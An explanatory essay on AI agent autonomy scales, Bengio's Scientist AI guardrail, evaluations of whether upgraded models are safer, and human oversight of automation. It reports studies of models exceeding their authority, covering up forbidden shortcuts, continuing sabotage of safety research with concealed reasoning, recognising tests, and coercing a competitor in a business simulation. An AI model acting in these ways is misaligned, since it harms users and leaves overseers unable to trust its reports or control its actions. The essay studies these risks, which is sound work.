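- **Level 3, consultant:** The agent leads and asks the user for advice, for example on which literature to explore. The user can pause it and request changes but may be unable to take over.
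- **Level 4, approver:** The agent contacts the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants approval for a consequential action.
- **Level 5, observer:** The agent produces the whole report. The user can read its activity log and press an emergency off-switch, but cannot otherwise intervene.

A very capable agent therefore has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a weak agent that does simple calculations in the background all day can have a lot. Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from "agency", which depends largely on an agent's tools and roughly corresponds to action space.

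Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI*, also separate capability from autonomy, but connect them more closely. In their account, greater capability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy, but nobody has to use them. Even if fully self-driving cars become common, for example, a learner may still need a manual one. Morris and colleagues name their levels after the AI's role, so a "consultant" is the AI in their scheme but the user in Feng's.

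| Level | User's role (Feng) | AI's role (Morris) | Example risks (Morris) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not included | No AI | No new risks |
| 1 | Operator | Tool | Loss of skills, disruption of established industries |
| 2 | Collaborator | Consultant | Over-trust, radicalisation, targeted manipulation |
| 3 | Consultant | Collaborator | One-sided emotional attachment, rapid social change |
| 4 | Approver | Expert | Mass job losses, widespread loss of purpose |
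| 5 | Observer | Agent | Misalignment, concentration of power |

These risks differ in kind, so the table does not show a steady rise in danger. A recommender system that radicalises its users is only at level 2, but it could do more harm than a level 4 system that helps a laboratory study proteins. Capability can also reduce some risks. Morris and colleagues expect expert-level general systems to make fewer mistakes on tasks, and note that the higher levels of autonomy may work well only if a system knows when to ask for help.

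### One coding agent on three scales

Suppose a company uses one model for programming in three ways. It can suggest lines of code while a programmer types. It can fix a bug and test the repair in a sandbox, then ask the programmer to approve the change. Or it can fix the bug and release the new version to customers, while the programmer can only watch or switch it off. These arrangements would probably fall on the scales as follows.

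| Arrangement | Mitchell and colleagues | Feng and colleagues | Morris and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests code | Simple processor | Level 1 | Level 2 |
| Fixes and tests, then asks for approval | Fully autonomous, by their table | Level 4 | Level 4 |
| Fixes, tests and releases alone | Fully autonomous | Level 5 | Level 5 |

The model's capability is the same in every row, which supports the claim that developers can choose autonomy separately from capability. But the scales classify the middle row differently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which compares several of these scales, reports that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, although they are already common by the wording of Mitchell's table. A regulator who bans "full autonomy" therefore has to specify whether the approval step or the ability to run new code matters more.

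*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the five levels of Feng's scale to assess risk and requires stricter controls at the higher ones. Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates", in which an outside body would state the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would have to renew the certificate after changing the model, the tools or the environment.

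Their proposed test for the certificates partly undermines the separation of autonomy from capability. The tester first runs the agent without help and rates it level 5 if it succeeds often enough. If it fails, the tester adds approvals, then advice, and so on until it succeeds. A better model needs less help, so it can get a higher rating even if the developer has not changed how the agent involves its user. To certify a ceiling on autonomy, a tester would also have to check whether the agent waits for approval when it could succeed without approval.

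A lower level is not always much safer, either. Feng and colleagues give the example of two agents that try to earn money, one at level 5 and one at level 4 that needs a simple approval. If the user approves without thinking, the two agents pose similar risks.

### Autonomy as one of four dimensions

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) treats autonomy as only one part of an agent's profile. It also grades efficacy (how much an agent can affect its environment), goal complexity (how elaborate a plan it can pursue) and generality (how many kinds of task it can do). Each scale runs from 0 to 5, and the paper applies the scales to four systems.

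| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

A rule based only on autonomy would treat AlphaGo and Claude alike, because they have the same autonomy score. But Claude can operate a computer, so it has far more ways to do harm than AlphaGo, which can only place stones in a game.

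The efficacy score combines the agent's impact with the kind of environment it works in. For agents that can do more than observe, the scores in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's grid follow a simple pattern:

**efficacy = impact + environment − 1**

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's grid scores an agent's impact as 1 if it is constrained, 2 if intermediate and 3 if comprehensive. It scores the environment as 1 for a simulation, 2 if people must carry out the agent's suggestions, and 3 for the physical world. A robot with constrained impact and an agent with complete control of a simulation both score 3, although the robot could crush someone's hand and the other agent can't harm anyone unless it gets out of the simulation. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the grid as a rough guide whose weights may need adjusting.

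They oppose full autonomy too, but allow an exception if an agent's effects are wholly contained, its capabilities are significantly limited and it is robustly aligned. Feng and colleagues also think careful development of level 5 agents may be justified in a closed environment. In these accounts, full autonomy is dangerous mainly when combined with other properties. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) describes the combination as high autonomy, intelligence and generality. On that view, developers could keep a system intelligent and general if they removed its autonomy.

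### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, wants to build such a system. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, call it "Scientist AI". They accept that more capable agents are more dangerous, but attribute much of this danger to training. A model that imitates people may pick up their drive for self-preservation, and a model that developers reward for results may learn that staying switched on helps it achieve those results.

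Scientist AI would have two main parts. A world model would generate theories that explain the available data, and an inference machine would use them to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. A medical researcher could ask how likely a drug is to work and which experiment would best distinguish between rival explanations. The researcher would then decide what to do. The system could also act as a guardrail for an AI agent by estimating the chance that a proposed action will cause harm and blocking the action if the chance is too high.

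The plan separates understanding from acting in the data, the training and the surrounding software. In the data, most text becomes a record of what someone said. If a person wrote "I don't want to die", the system learns that a person wrote this and tries to explain why, rather than learning to continue in the same voice.

During training, developers never reward Scientist AI for the effects of its answers. Suppose it predicts that a bank will fail, and the prediction makes customers panic, which causes the bank to fail. If developers rewarded predictions that came true after release, they would encourage the system to cause events it could predict. They instead train it on a fixed set of data, so it gets no reward for a self-fulfilling prediction. Separate code that people can inspect carries out any action, such as a web search.

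Bengio and colleagues expect such a system to become safer with more computing power. Its training objective has a single best solution, the correct probabilities given the data and the system's starting assumptions, and more computation should bring the system closer to that solution. If they are right, greater capability would make the predictor itself more trustworthy, whereas they expect it to make agents less trustworthy.

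### Progress in 2026

LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded to develop the idea, published a mathematical safety argument in July 2026. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue that training is very unlikely to produce a predictor with a hidden harmful plan. To carry out such a plan, the predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, or by a very large amount. They derive this limit:

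**probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R**

Before any training, they group possible predictors by how well each meets the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. If C is instead a billion, the limit is 100%, which gives no reassurance.

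Bengio and colleagues expect R to be small because coordinated deception needs many precise errors, and C to be small because training never rewards harmful consequences. Both reasons are plausible, but nobody has yet measured R or C in a large trained system. The paper gives requirements for turning raw text into records of who said what, but no finished algorithm. The result does not cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse.

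The paper also describes how the guardrail would decide whether to release an answer. It compares the risk of harm with and without the answer:

**added risk = log-odds of harm with the answer − log-odds of harm without it**

The log-odds of harm are the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of harm. An answer that raises *p* from 0.1% to 1% raises the log-odds by about 2.3, so a system with a threshold of 1 would withhold it. Because the guardrail measures only the added risk, it doesn't block a doctor's question just because the patient is already very ill.

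Canada is contributing C$150 million and Germany €100 million to a joint project with LawZero, according to TVN24's Polish news report *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*. The money may let researchers test whether the theory works in practice.

The year's incidents have also made the concern about hidden goals more concrete. In a September blog post, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio writes that agents coordinated towards goals nobody had specified. Neither a predictor nor the models behind the agents could have carried out those attacks without tools, so the incidents support restricting action space at least as much as they support a new way of training.

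### Commercial pressure

Companies may not accept limits on autonomy, because customers pay for systems that do work for them. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged this in 2025, citing an estimate that human-level AI could be worth about $10 quadrillion. They also warn that competition among companies and countries favours more autonomous systems. Feng and colleagues add that the usual tests reward agents for finishing tasks on their own.

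The pressure is stronger at some levels than at others, however. Suppose an IT agent takes 10,000 actions a month and an engineer needs two minutes to approve each one. Full review takes 333 hours a month, roughly the work of two engineers. If only 2% of the actions are consequential, reviewing just those takes under seven hours. A company therefore has a strong reason to stop reviewing every action but saves little more by removing the engineer altogether.

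This supports the position of Mitchell and colleagues, who oppose only full autonomy and think semi-autonomous systems offer a better balance of risk and benefit. But the saving depends on identifying the right 2%, which Feng and colleagues consider difficult. Delay can also cost more than labour. If an agent has to wait until morning for approval, its owner may lose business to a competitor whose agent works through the night.

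Certificates would let customers see how much autonomy an agent has, but a company under pressure could do without one. Bengio and colleagues think only international coordination can end the race. They hope countries will find it easier to agree on limits if non-agentic AI can provide many of the same benefits, such as faster medical research. They also propose the guardrail for companies that build agents anyway. It could make those agents less dangerous, though it would not remove the pressure towards autonomy.

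### Turning a predictor into an agent

A non-agentic system may also soon become part of an agent. Suppose someone wants to break into a company's payroll system. They could write a short program that repeatedly queries Scientist AI for the command most likely to help, runs that command and adds the result to the next query. The program and Scientist AI would together pursue a goal, even though Scientist AI has none of its own. Bengio and colleagues described this possibility in 2025, and the 2026 paper explicitly excludes the safety of such agents from its guarantee.

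They reply that the goal would at least be in the program, where people can read it, and not hidden in the model. The program can also submit each command to the guardrail, and an honest predictor has no goal that would lead it to understate the danger. This is an advantage for a company that wants its agent to behave well. Even then, the most promising plan may involve gaining money or access that nobody intended the agent to have, so the guardrail has to recognise this as harmful.

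The reply does little against someone who leaves out the guardrail in order to cause harm. Bengio and colleagues would rely on security measures and the law to stop such people. Bengio says the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. LawZero would therefore have to build a predictor as capable as the strongest agents to guard against them, and a thief who copied that predictor could turn it into an agent with only a short program.

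## Whether a more capable system is safer in the same job

Most of the dangers described so far arise when a better system gets harder work, wider permissions or less supervision, or when someone misuses it. Suppose instead that a company upgrades the model in its IT agent and changes nothing else, so the agent handles the same kinds of ticket with the same permissions, and the same engineers check its work. According to the fourth view, the upgrade makes the company safer.

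The argument that a more capable system is safer is strongest for mistakes that come from misunderstanding. If an engineer tells a weak model to clear out unused accounts, it may delete the account of someone on parental leave. A better model is more likely to check the staff calendar, or to ask. It also needs fewer attempts to finish a repair and leaves fewer repairs half done. A company that keeps the old model therefore accepts errors it could have avoided.

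To dispute the claim that a more capable system is safer in the same job, a critic has to show that something gets worse as capability increases. The three things to measure are how often the system goes wrong on average, how much its results vary when it repeats the same task, and how often it does something rare and serious. Greater capability may improve one of these and worsen another.

### The driverless car

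Outside language models, the best case for the fourth view is the driverless taxi with a limited operating area. Its maker chooses the streets, speeds and weather in which it may drive, and can test it under those conditions beforehand. If the limits exclude dense fog, the taxi stays in the depot when there is dense fog. A human driving licence is much less restrictive, and lets someone who learned in a quiet town drive into a city in a snowstorm. The driverless taxi also removes the risk of a driver who is drunk, asleep or reading messages.

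A driverless car is highly automated, and nobody inside can correct it, so a steering fault would get the worst controllability rating under ISO 26262. But losing the driver matters less if the software rarely needs correcting. Suppose, with invented figures, that one system makes ten dangerous errors per million miles and a human supervisor catches eight of them, while a better system makes one error and has no supervisor. The driverless car then has one uncaught error per million miles, and the supervised car has two.

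This argument depends on the narrow operating area. An engineer who knows every junction on the route can test the software at each one. The same software might be much more dangerous on unfamiliar mountain roads, even at the same level of automation.

A fair comparison with human drivers also has to use the same roads. Suppose people have two injury crashes per million miles across the country but four in the dense city where the taxi works. A taxi with three would have a worse rate than the national average but still be safer than the drivers around it. The types of crash have to match too. A taxi company can record every scrape from its sensor data, while many human drivers never report theirs, so injury crashes are a better basis for comparison than all collisions.

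Deaths are much harder to compare because they are rare. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles. A taxi fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is lower. It could show a lower rate of minor injuries after far fewer miles. Since every taxi runs the same software, a faulty update could put the same mistake into the whole fleet overnight, which doesn't happen with human drivers.

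### Fewer unwanted actions on average

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview provides the most detailed evidence from language models for the fourth view. Anthropic ran the same tests on this model and earlier Claude models, which is close to giving them the same job.

One test puts a model partway through a difficult repair of a simulated live computer system, with little time, no way to reach a person, and a temptation to do something destructive that nobody has authorised. Mythos Preview took a destructive action in 0.3% of cases and was ineffective in another 0.5%, for example because it gave up without looking for a safe alternative. Both rates were lower than those of Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Counting both kinds of failure matters because a model could otherwise get a perfect score by refusing to do anything.

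Other tests in the system card point the same way.

| Test | What the model faces | Result for Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding problems | Problems with no honest solution | Cheated slightly less often than earlier Claude models |
| Impossible office tasks | For example, a request to forward an email that does not exist | Much less likely than Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 to invent a way round, such as writing the email itself |
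| Replayed coding sessions | Real sessions, cut off just before a model did something destructive | Destructive less often than Opus 4.6 |
| Coding conduct | More than 100 tasks, scored on six qualities such as caution and following instructions | Scored higher than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 on all six |
| Automated audit | About 2,300 simulated encounters, many of them designed to provoke bad behaviour | Deceptive behaviour and successful misuse both fell by more than half from Opus 4.6 |

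The model still sometimes put its own judgement ahead of its instructions. In one coding task, the user asked it to run a particular command, and it rewrote several files instead.

Anthropic designed these tests, ran them and used its own models to mark many of them. The two judges in the automated audit were Mythos Preview itself and a version of Opus 4.6, and Anthropic found that the choice of judge did not change the overall trends. It also ran a smaller, publicly available audit in which models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did the scoring. An early version of Mythos Preview also came at or near the top in that audit, so the result is probably not due to judges favouring themselves.

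The model's ability to recognise tests is a bigger problem. Researchers examined its internal activity and, in about 29% of the audit transcripts, found signs of unstated reasoning about whether it was being tested. Some of its good behaviour may therefore not carry over to real work. Anthropic had not applied this method to earlier models, so it is unclear whether test recognition skews the comparison in the newer model's favour.

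It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement came from capability, because a new model usually differs from the old one in safety training as well as skill. Anthropic credits both. The early versions of Mythos Preview suggest that training mattered a lot. They were already very capable, but nearly all the significant incidents in internal use involved them. Anthropic then changed the training to address such behaviour, and the final version did better on the test of destructive actions.

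Replacing Opus 4.6 with Mythos Preview in the same job would probably reduce the number of unwanted actions, and the reason may not matter to a customer who is only deciding whether to upgrade. But the customer can't assume that every upgrade will do this, because another developer might improve a model's skill without improving its conduct.

### Variation when an agent repeats a task

A company cannot tell from a lower average error rate which tasks will go wrong. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) therefore measured reliability separately from accuracy in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had released between early 2024 and mid-2026, using 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench.

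Each agent attempted every task five times. If *p* is the share of attempts that succeed, the score for consistency on that task is:

**consistency = (2p − 1)²**

An agent that succeeds all five times scores 1, one that succeeds four times scores 0.36, and one that succeeds three times scores 0.04. An agent that fails all five times also scores 1, because its user at least knows what to expect.

This kind of consistency can let a less capable model make fewer mistakes in the same job. Suppose an old model always succeeds on half of the company's ticket types and always fails on the other half. The company gives the second half to its engineers, and the model stops making mistakes. A new model succeeds on 90% of tickets of every type, compared with the old model's 50% overall. But if the company simply has it take over the tickets the old model was handling, it gets a tenth of them wrong,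 and nobody can say in advance which ones.

Real models are not as extreme as this, but the study found that their consistency had improved little. Overall reliability rose only slightly over 24 months of releases, with moderate gains on the customer-service tasks and almost none on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more from one attempt to the next because they have more ways to solve a problem. Results varied even though they had turned off the adjustable randomness in the models' output where they could.

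Other parts of reliability changed in different ways:

- **Technical faults:** Most models coped well when the researchers made tools fail at random or changed the format of the data.
- **Wording:** Many models did worse when the researchers rephrased an instruction without changing its meaning. The latest ones were modestly better.
- **Confidence:** Recent models gave more realistic estimates of how often they would succeed. On GAIA they were no better at telling which particular answers were wrong, and some of the newest were worse.
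- **Rule violations:** The newest models broke the rules of the customer-service job much less often. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, and serious violations were rare.

The last result supports the fourth view, and it is more independent than Anthropic's because academic researchers measured it across three companies. But they used an AI model to judge the violations, and 26 tasks are too few to reveal much about rare violations. They also tested only one set-up for each benchmark, and another might produce more consistent agents.

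Consistency matters most when nobody checks the work. An assistant that is right 90% of the time can be very useful to a programmer who reads every suggestion, even if its errors are unpredictable. The same errors cause losses when a customer-service agent issues refunds without review. Rabanser and colleagues therefore recommend stricter reliability requirements for agents with more autonomy.

### Random and systematic errors

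It also matters whether an agent makes the same mistake each time or a different one. If an IT agent always treats inactive accounts as safe to delete, the error is systematic. If it deletes one on Monday and leaves an identical one alone on Tuesday, the error is partly random.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked how the mix changes as models improve. They gave models the same questions many times, usually at least 30, and split the error into two parts:

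**error = bias² + variance**

Bias is how far the model's typical answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around the typical one. The paper calls the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". A model that picks the same wrong option every time has an error-incoherence of 0. A model whose typical answer is right but whose answers sometimes vary from it at random has an error-incoherence of 1.

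The clearest finding is that models were more incoherent on questions that made them reason for longer. This held for Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. It is partly because such questions are harder, but Hägele and colleagues also compared a model's longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were much more incoherent, although about as accurate. The researchers also found more incoherence in software repairs that took more steps.

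The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, were more accurate on a general knowledge test. On easy questions, a smaller share of the larger models' errors was random. On the hardest questions, that share stayed level or rose with size, though this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. Larger models reduced bias much faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

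Variance can make up a larger share of a larger model's error even when that model behaves less erratically, so these results are easy to misread. Suppose a small model has an error of 40, with 20 from bias and 20 from variance, and a larger one has an error of 10, with 3 from bias and 7 from variance. Variance's share has risen from 50% to 70%, but the larger model has less of both kinds of error in the same job. In the actual experiment, accuracy improved fastest on the hardest questions, as the fourth view would predict.

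The share of errors that are random still affects which remedy works. If three copies of an agent each make a wrong decision 10% of the time, independently, a majority will be wrong only 2.8% of the time. If all three hold the same false belief, the vote is wrong as often as each copy. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers reduced variance but left bias unchanged. They warn that this is often impractical for actions in the world, because an agent can't repeat an action such as deleting a database and average the results. The agent can still ask several copies whether to delete the database before it acts.

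Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI will more often look like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This would be good news for people who worry about scheming, but the evidence is limited. By late 2026, the models they tested were more than a year behind the best. Most of the tests had a clearly correct answer, and the researchers say that bias could dominate if developers train a model towards a badly chosen goal. Even if their conclusion holds, failures that resemble industrial accidents can be extremely serious.

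### Doing more than the user asked

An agent can complete a task correctly and still do something it wasn't authorized to do. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, built a test for this from 44 documented cases. In one, the user lets an agent look up an error on a programming forum. The agent finds the right fix, but also uses the user's account to post a reply containing private code.

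The researchers, mainly from Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon University, expanded the 44 cases into 286 tasks. They ran each task with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort, and in three "harnesses" (the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step), for a total of 6,864 runs. The test environment deliberately did not block the forbidden actions, and the agent could ask a simulated user questions. In 19.2% of runs, the agent did something outside its authority.

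| Model | Tasks completed | Exceeded authority, low effort | Exceeded authority, high effort | Exceeded authority, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.7% | 17.0% | 13.9% | 15.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95.1% | 16.2% | 19.6% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83.1% | 19.7% | 19.6% | 19.6% |
| GLM 5.3 | 94.8% | 24.1% | 23.2% | 23.7% |

On average, more reasoning barely changed how often models exceeded their authority, but GPT-5.6 Sol did so less often when it reasoned more, and Sonnet 5 did so more often. Extra reasoning can help a model notice a limit, but it can also help the model find other actions to take.

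Across the 24 combinations of model, effort and harness, Zhang and colleagues found no correlation between completing tasks and exceeding authority, so a high completion rate does not guarantee restraint. The finding is weaker evidence about capability, because three of the four models completed about 95% of the tasks, which were therefore too easy to separate stronger models from weaker ones. The models also come from four different developers, so the study does not show whether a new version of any model behaves better than the last.

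On average, the harness mattered much less than the model. The rate at which agents exceeded their authority ranged from 18.1% to 19.7% across the three harnesses and from 15.4% to 23.7% across the four models. But the harness could make a large difference to a single model. GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authority in 13.5% of runs in OpenAI's harness and 18.9% in Anthropic's. That 5.4-point difference is larger than the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Sonnet 5. A company that upgrades its model and harness at the same time may not know which change affected the agent's behaviour.

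In matched pairs of tasks, agents exceeded their authority more often under ordinary pressures (23.5% of runs) than when the task contained malicious instructions (17.6%). This may be because developers have trained models more to resist attacks than to respect everyday limits. Agents also overstepped at similar rates whether or not the forbidden action would do direct harm.

Agents that asked the user a question before finishing exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that didn't ask. This doesn't prove that asking prevented the problem, since careful agents may be more likely both to ask and to stay within their authority. In 214 of the 313 runs in which an agent both asked a question and exceeded its authority, the agent asked its first question only after its first forbidden action.

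Zhang and colleagues also repeated 30 of the tasks three times in every set-up. Agents finished the task within their authority in 75.7% of single runs, and did so all three times in 63.6% of cases. If every run had the same independent chance of success, agents would have succeeded all three times in only 43% of cases. So the failures tended to recur with the same tasks and set-ups. This makes them easier to find in advance, but less likely to disappear if the agent tries again.

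The researchers built the tasks around situations in which agents had already gone wrong, and left the forbidden route open, so the one-in-five figure does not estimate how often agents overstep in ordinary office work. But they counted only the forbidden actions on a list written for each task, so they missed any others. The tasks also had a five-minute limit, and longer jobs may offer more opportunities to overstep.

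### Rare and serious acts

We learn least from average scores about the most damaging acts. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of early versions of Mythos Preview, it found that the model clearly covered up wrongdoing in fewer than one in a million coding sessions. In one known case, the model came across the exact answer to an estimation problem by a forbidden method. It then worked out its own answer and took care that the result was not suspiciously accurate.

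If something happens once in a million sessions, an audit of 2,300 sessions has about a 0.2% chance of including it. As a rule of thumb, if an event never occurs in *n* independent trials, its true rate is probably below 3/*n*. A model that does nothing destructive in 1,000 trials could still do so as often as once in 333 tasks, or 30 times a month in a company that gives it 10,000 tasks a month. Auditors can improve their chances of seeing a rare behaviour by concentrating on situations that provoke it, but their results then don't measure how common the behaviour is in normal use.

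Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview acted recklessly less often, but that its reckless acts tended to have more dramatic consequences, as its comparison with the mountain guide illustrates. Some of this extra damage doesn't depend on skill. When a researcher asked an early version to stop one test running on a server, it stopped all similar tests, including those of other users. A weaker model with the same permissions could have done that too, and tighter permissions would have prevented either model from doing it.

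Outside testers saw no case in which Mythos Preview began to sabotage AI safety research on its own. They also tested what it did when given the record of a task in which small acts of sabotage had already taken place and asked to carry on. An early version continued the sabotage in 12% of cases and a later one in 7%, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6 and 4% for Sonnet 4.6.

When Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its output did not match its private reasoning in 65% of cases, which suggests concealment, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6. If the 65% applies to the early version, that version continued the sabotage with signs of concealment in about 8% of all cases, compared with 0.15% for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview therefore did much worse than Opus 4.6 in a test that gave every model the same task. But the situation was artificial, since the sabotage had to begin before the model took over, and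 Anthropic considers the weakness fairly narrow.

A second outside test shows that following instructions well can also be harmful. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had an early version of Mythos Preview run a simulated vending machine business in competition with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Andon Labs told it to earn more than its rivals and said that only the most profitable agents would survive the year. Mythos Preview made one competitor dependent on it for supplies, then threatened to cut them off unless it could dictate the competitor's prices. It also knowingly kept a duplicate shipment that the supplier had not charged for. Neither of the older models did anything like this. The instructions set no limits on how to make a profit, so the result counts against the fourth view's assumption that better obedience makes a system safer.

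These tests cannot show whether the rare cases outweigh the everyday gains. In the invented IT agent example, the better model reduced the expected harm in the same job by $1,500 a month. If the upgrade also brought the one-in-ten-million chance per task of losing records worth $100 million, that would add $10,000 a month to the expected harm, more than cancelling the gain. The company would need about 30 million trials without a disaster to rule out a chance that small. The upgrade could just as easily make a disaster less likely, and ordinary testing would not reveal that either.

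## Whether human supervision keeps up as systems improve

Ordinary testing can miss a one-in-ten-million disaster, so companies also rely on people to notice trouble while an agent is working. The case for upgrading an IT agent in the same job relied on the assumption that engineers would keep checking it as carefully as before. Decades of research on automation give reasons to doubt this. People who supervise a reliable system tend to watch it less closely, and they get less practice at the work they would have to take over.

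### Supervising a reliable machine

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained the problem using plants that run industrial processes. Designers automate the tasks they understand well and leave the operator with the rest. The operator also has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Bainbridge, a psychologist, gave several reasons why this goes badly:

- **Skill:** An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new setting with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and makes it oscillate. Operators lose this skill when they don't use it. They also take over mostly when something is wrong, which is when they need more skill than usual.
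- **Knowledge of the current state:** Operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who has to step in suddenly has no time for this.
- **Attention:** Even highly motivated people can't keep watching something on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can watch instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.
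- **Checking:** If a company installs a computer because it decides faster and better than a person, the person cannot check each decision in real time. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task".

The problems of skill and attention get worse as the system improves, because a system that rarely fails gives its operator little practice and little to notice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. She also suspected that the first generation of supervisors did well only because they had once done the work by hand. An IT department's current engineers can judge an agent's server repairs because they have repaired servers themselves, but their successors may not have.

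Mica Endsley, an engineer who studies how operators keep track of what is happening, later called this the "automation conundrum". Endsley (2017) wrote in *From Here to Autonomy* that as a system becomes more autonomous and reliable, its operators become less aware of the situation and less likely to be able to take over. In the slides *Situation Awareness and the Future of Automation*, Endsley attributes the loss of awareness to poorer monitoring, changes in the feedback people get from the system, and passively watching a task instead of doing it.

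A 2014 meta-analysis tested part of this idea by combining 18 experiments in which people worked with different degrees of automation. For each experiment, the researchers calculated a correlation between the degree of automation and how well people performed. A correlation of 1 means that performance rose with every increase in automation, and −1 means that it fell with every increase.

| Measure | Average correlation with more automation |
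|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 0.51 |
| Workload reported by the operator | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | −0.29 |
| Performance when the automation fails and the operator takes over | −0.34 |

More automation therefore helped during routine operation but caused harm when the automation failed. The harm was most likely when the automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. For the IT agent, this would be the step from reporting that a disk is full to deciding which files to delete.

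The benefit is much better established than the harm. The correlations for awareness and recovery only just reached statistical significance. The experiments also varied how much the automation did, not how good it was, so they are more direct evidence about autonomy than about capability.

Researchers still disagree about whether the pattern holds outside simple laboratory tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested expert operators on realistic control tasks in a full-scale simulator and disputed the trade-off for complex work. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the study had not properly tested the lumberjack effect, which is named for the idea that taller trees fall harder. Balfe et al., in *Impact of Automation*, studied another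 complex control environment and found that people reported less workload as automation increased, even during disruptions, and performed most consistently at the highest level of automation.

Studies of people supervising partly automated cars also disagree. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that some earlier studies found drivers looked away from the road much more often with the system on. On mental workload, it reports that some studies found a problem and others found about the same level as in manual driving.

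One response to the conundrum, which Young and Stanton argue for in *To automate or not to automate*, is for designers in safety-critical fields to hold automation back until it can take over a task completely. A company with an IT agent would give it whole types of ticket that it can handle without help, but not types that it nearly always gets right and that still need an alert engineer for the exceptions. It is hard to know when an agent has reached that point, since agents can fail unpredictably on tasks they usually complete.

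### Experiments with people who rely on AI

The automation experiments mostly compared more automation with less. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua directly tested the effect of better AI in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022). He hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 résumés each, gave some of them AI recommendations, and randomly varied how good the recommendations were.

Recruiters given a better AI made less accurate assessments than those given a worse one. They spent less time on the résumés and were more likely to accept the AI's choice automatically. Those with the worse AI had to keep thinking, and they got better at working with it. If people generally respond this way, a company can lose some or all of the benefit of an upgrade because its staff pay less attention. But the result may not apply equally to engineers who supervise agents, since recruiters make a judgement every time,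 while these engineers mostly see harmless actions and must spot a rare bad one.

A meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) covered 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to improve results when people were better than the AI at the task, and to worsen them when the AI was better. As AI improves, it will presumably outperform people at more tasks, and in those tasks people's corrections tend to do harm.

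More recent evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which traditionally asked its user to approve each command that might have side effects. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research company recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew it was a test, but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it.

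Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Fatigue therefore made supervision worse, but testers missed most of the dangerous commands even when fresh. Real users may reject more, since the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was about to replace most of these requests with an automated check. The experiment did not vary the quality of the AI, so it can't confirm Dell'Acqua's result.

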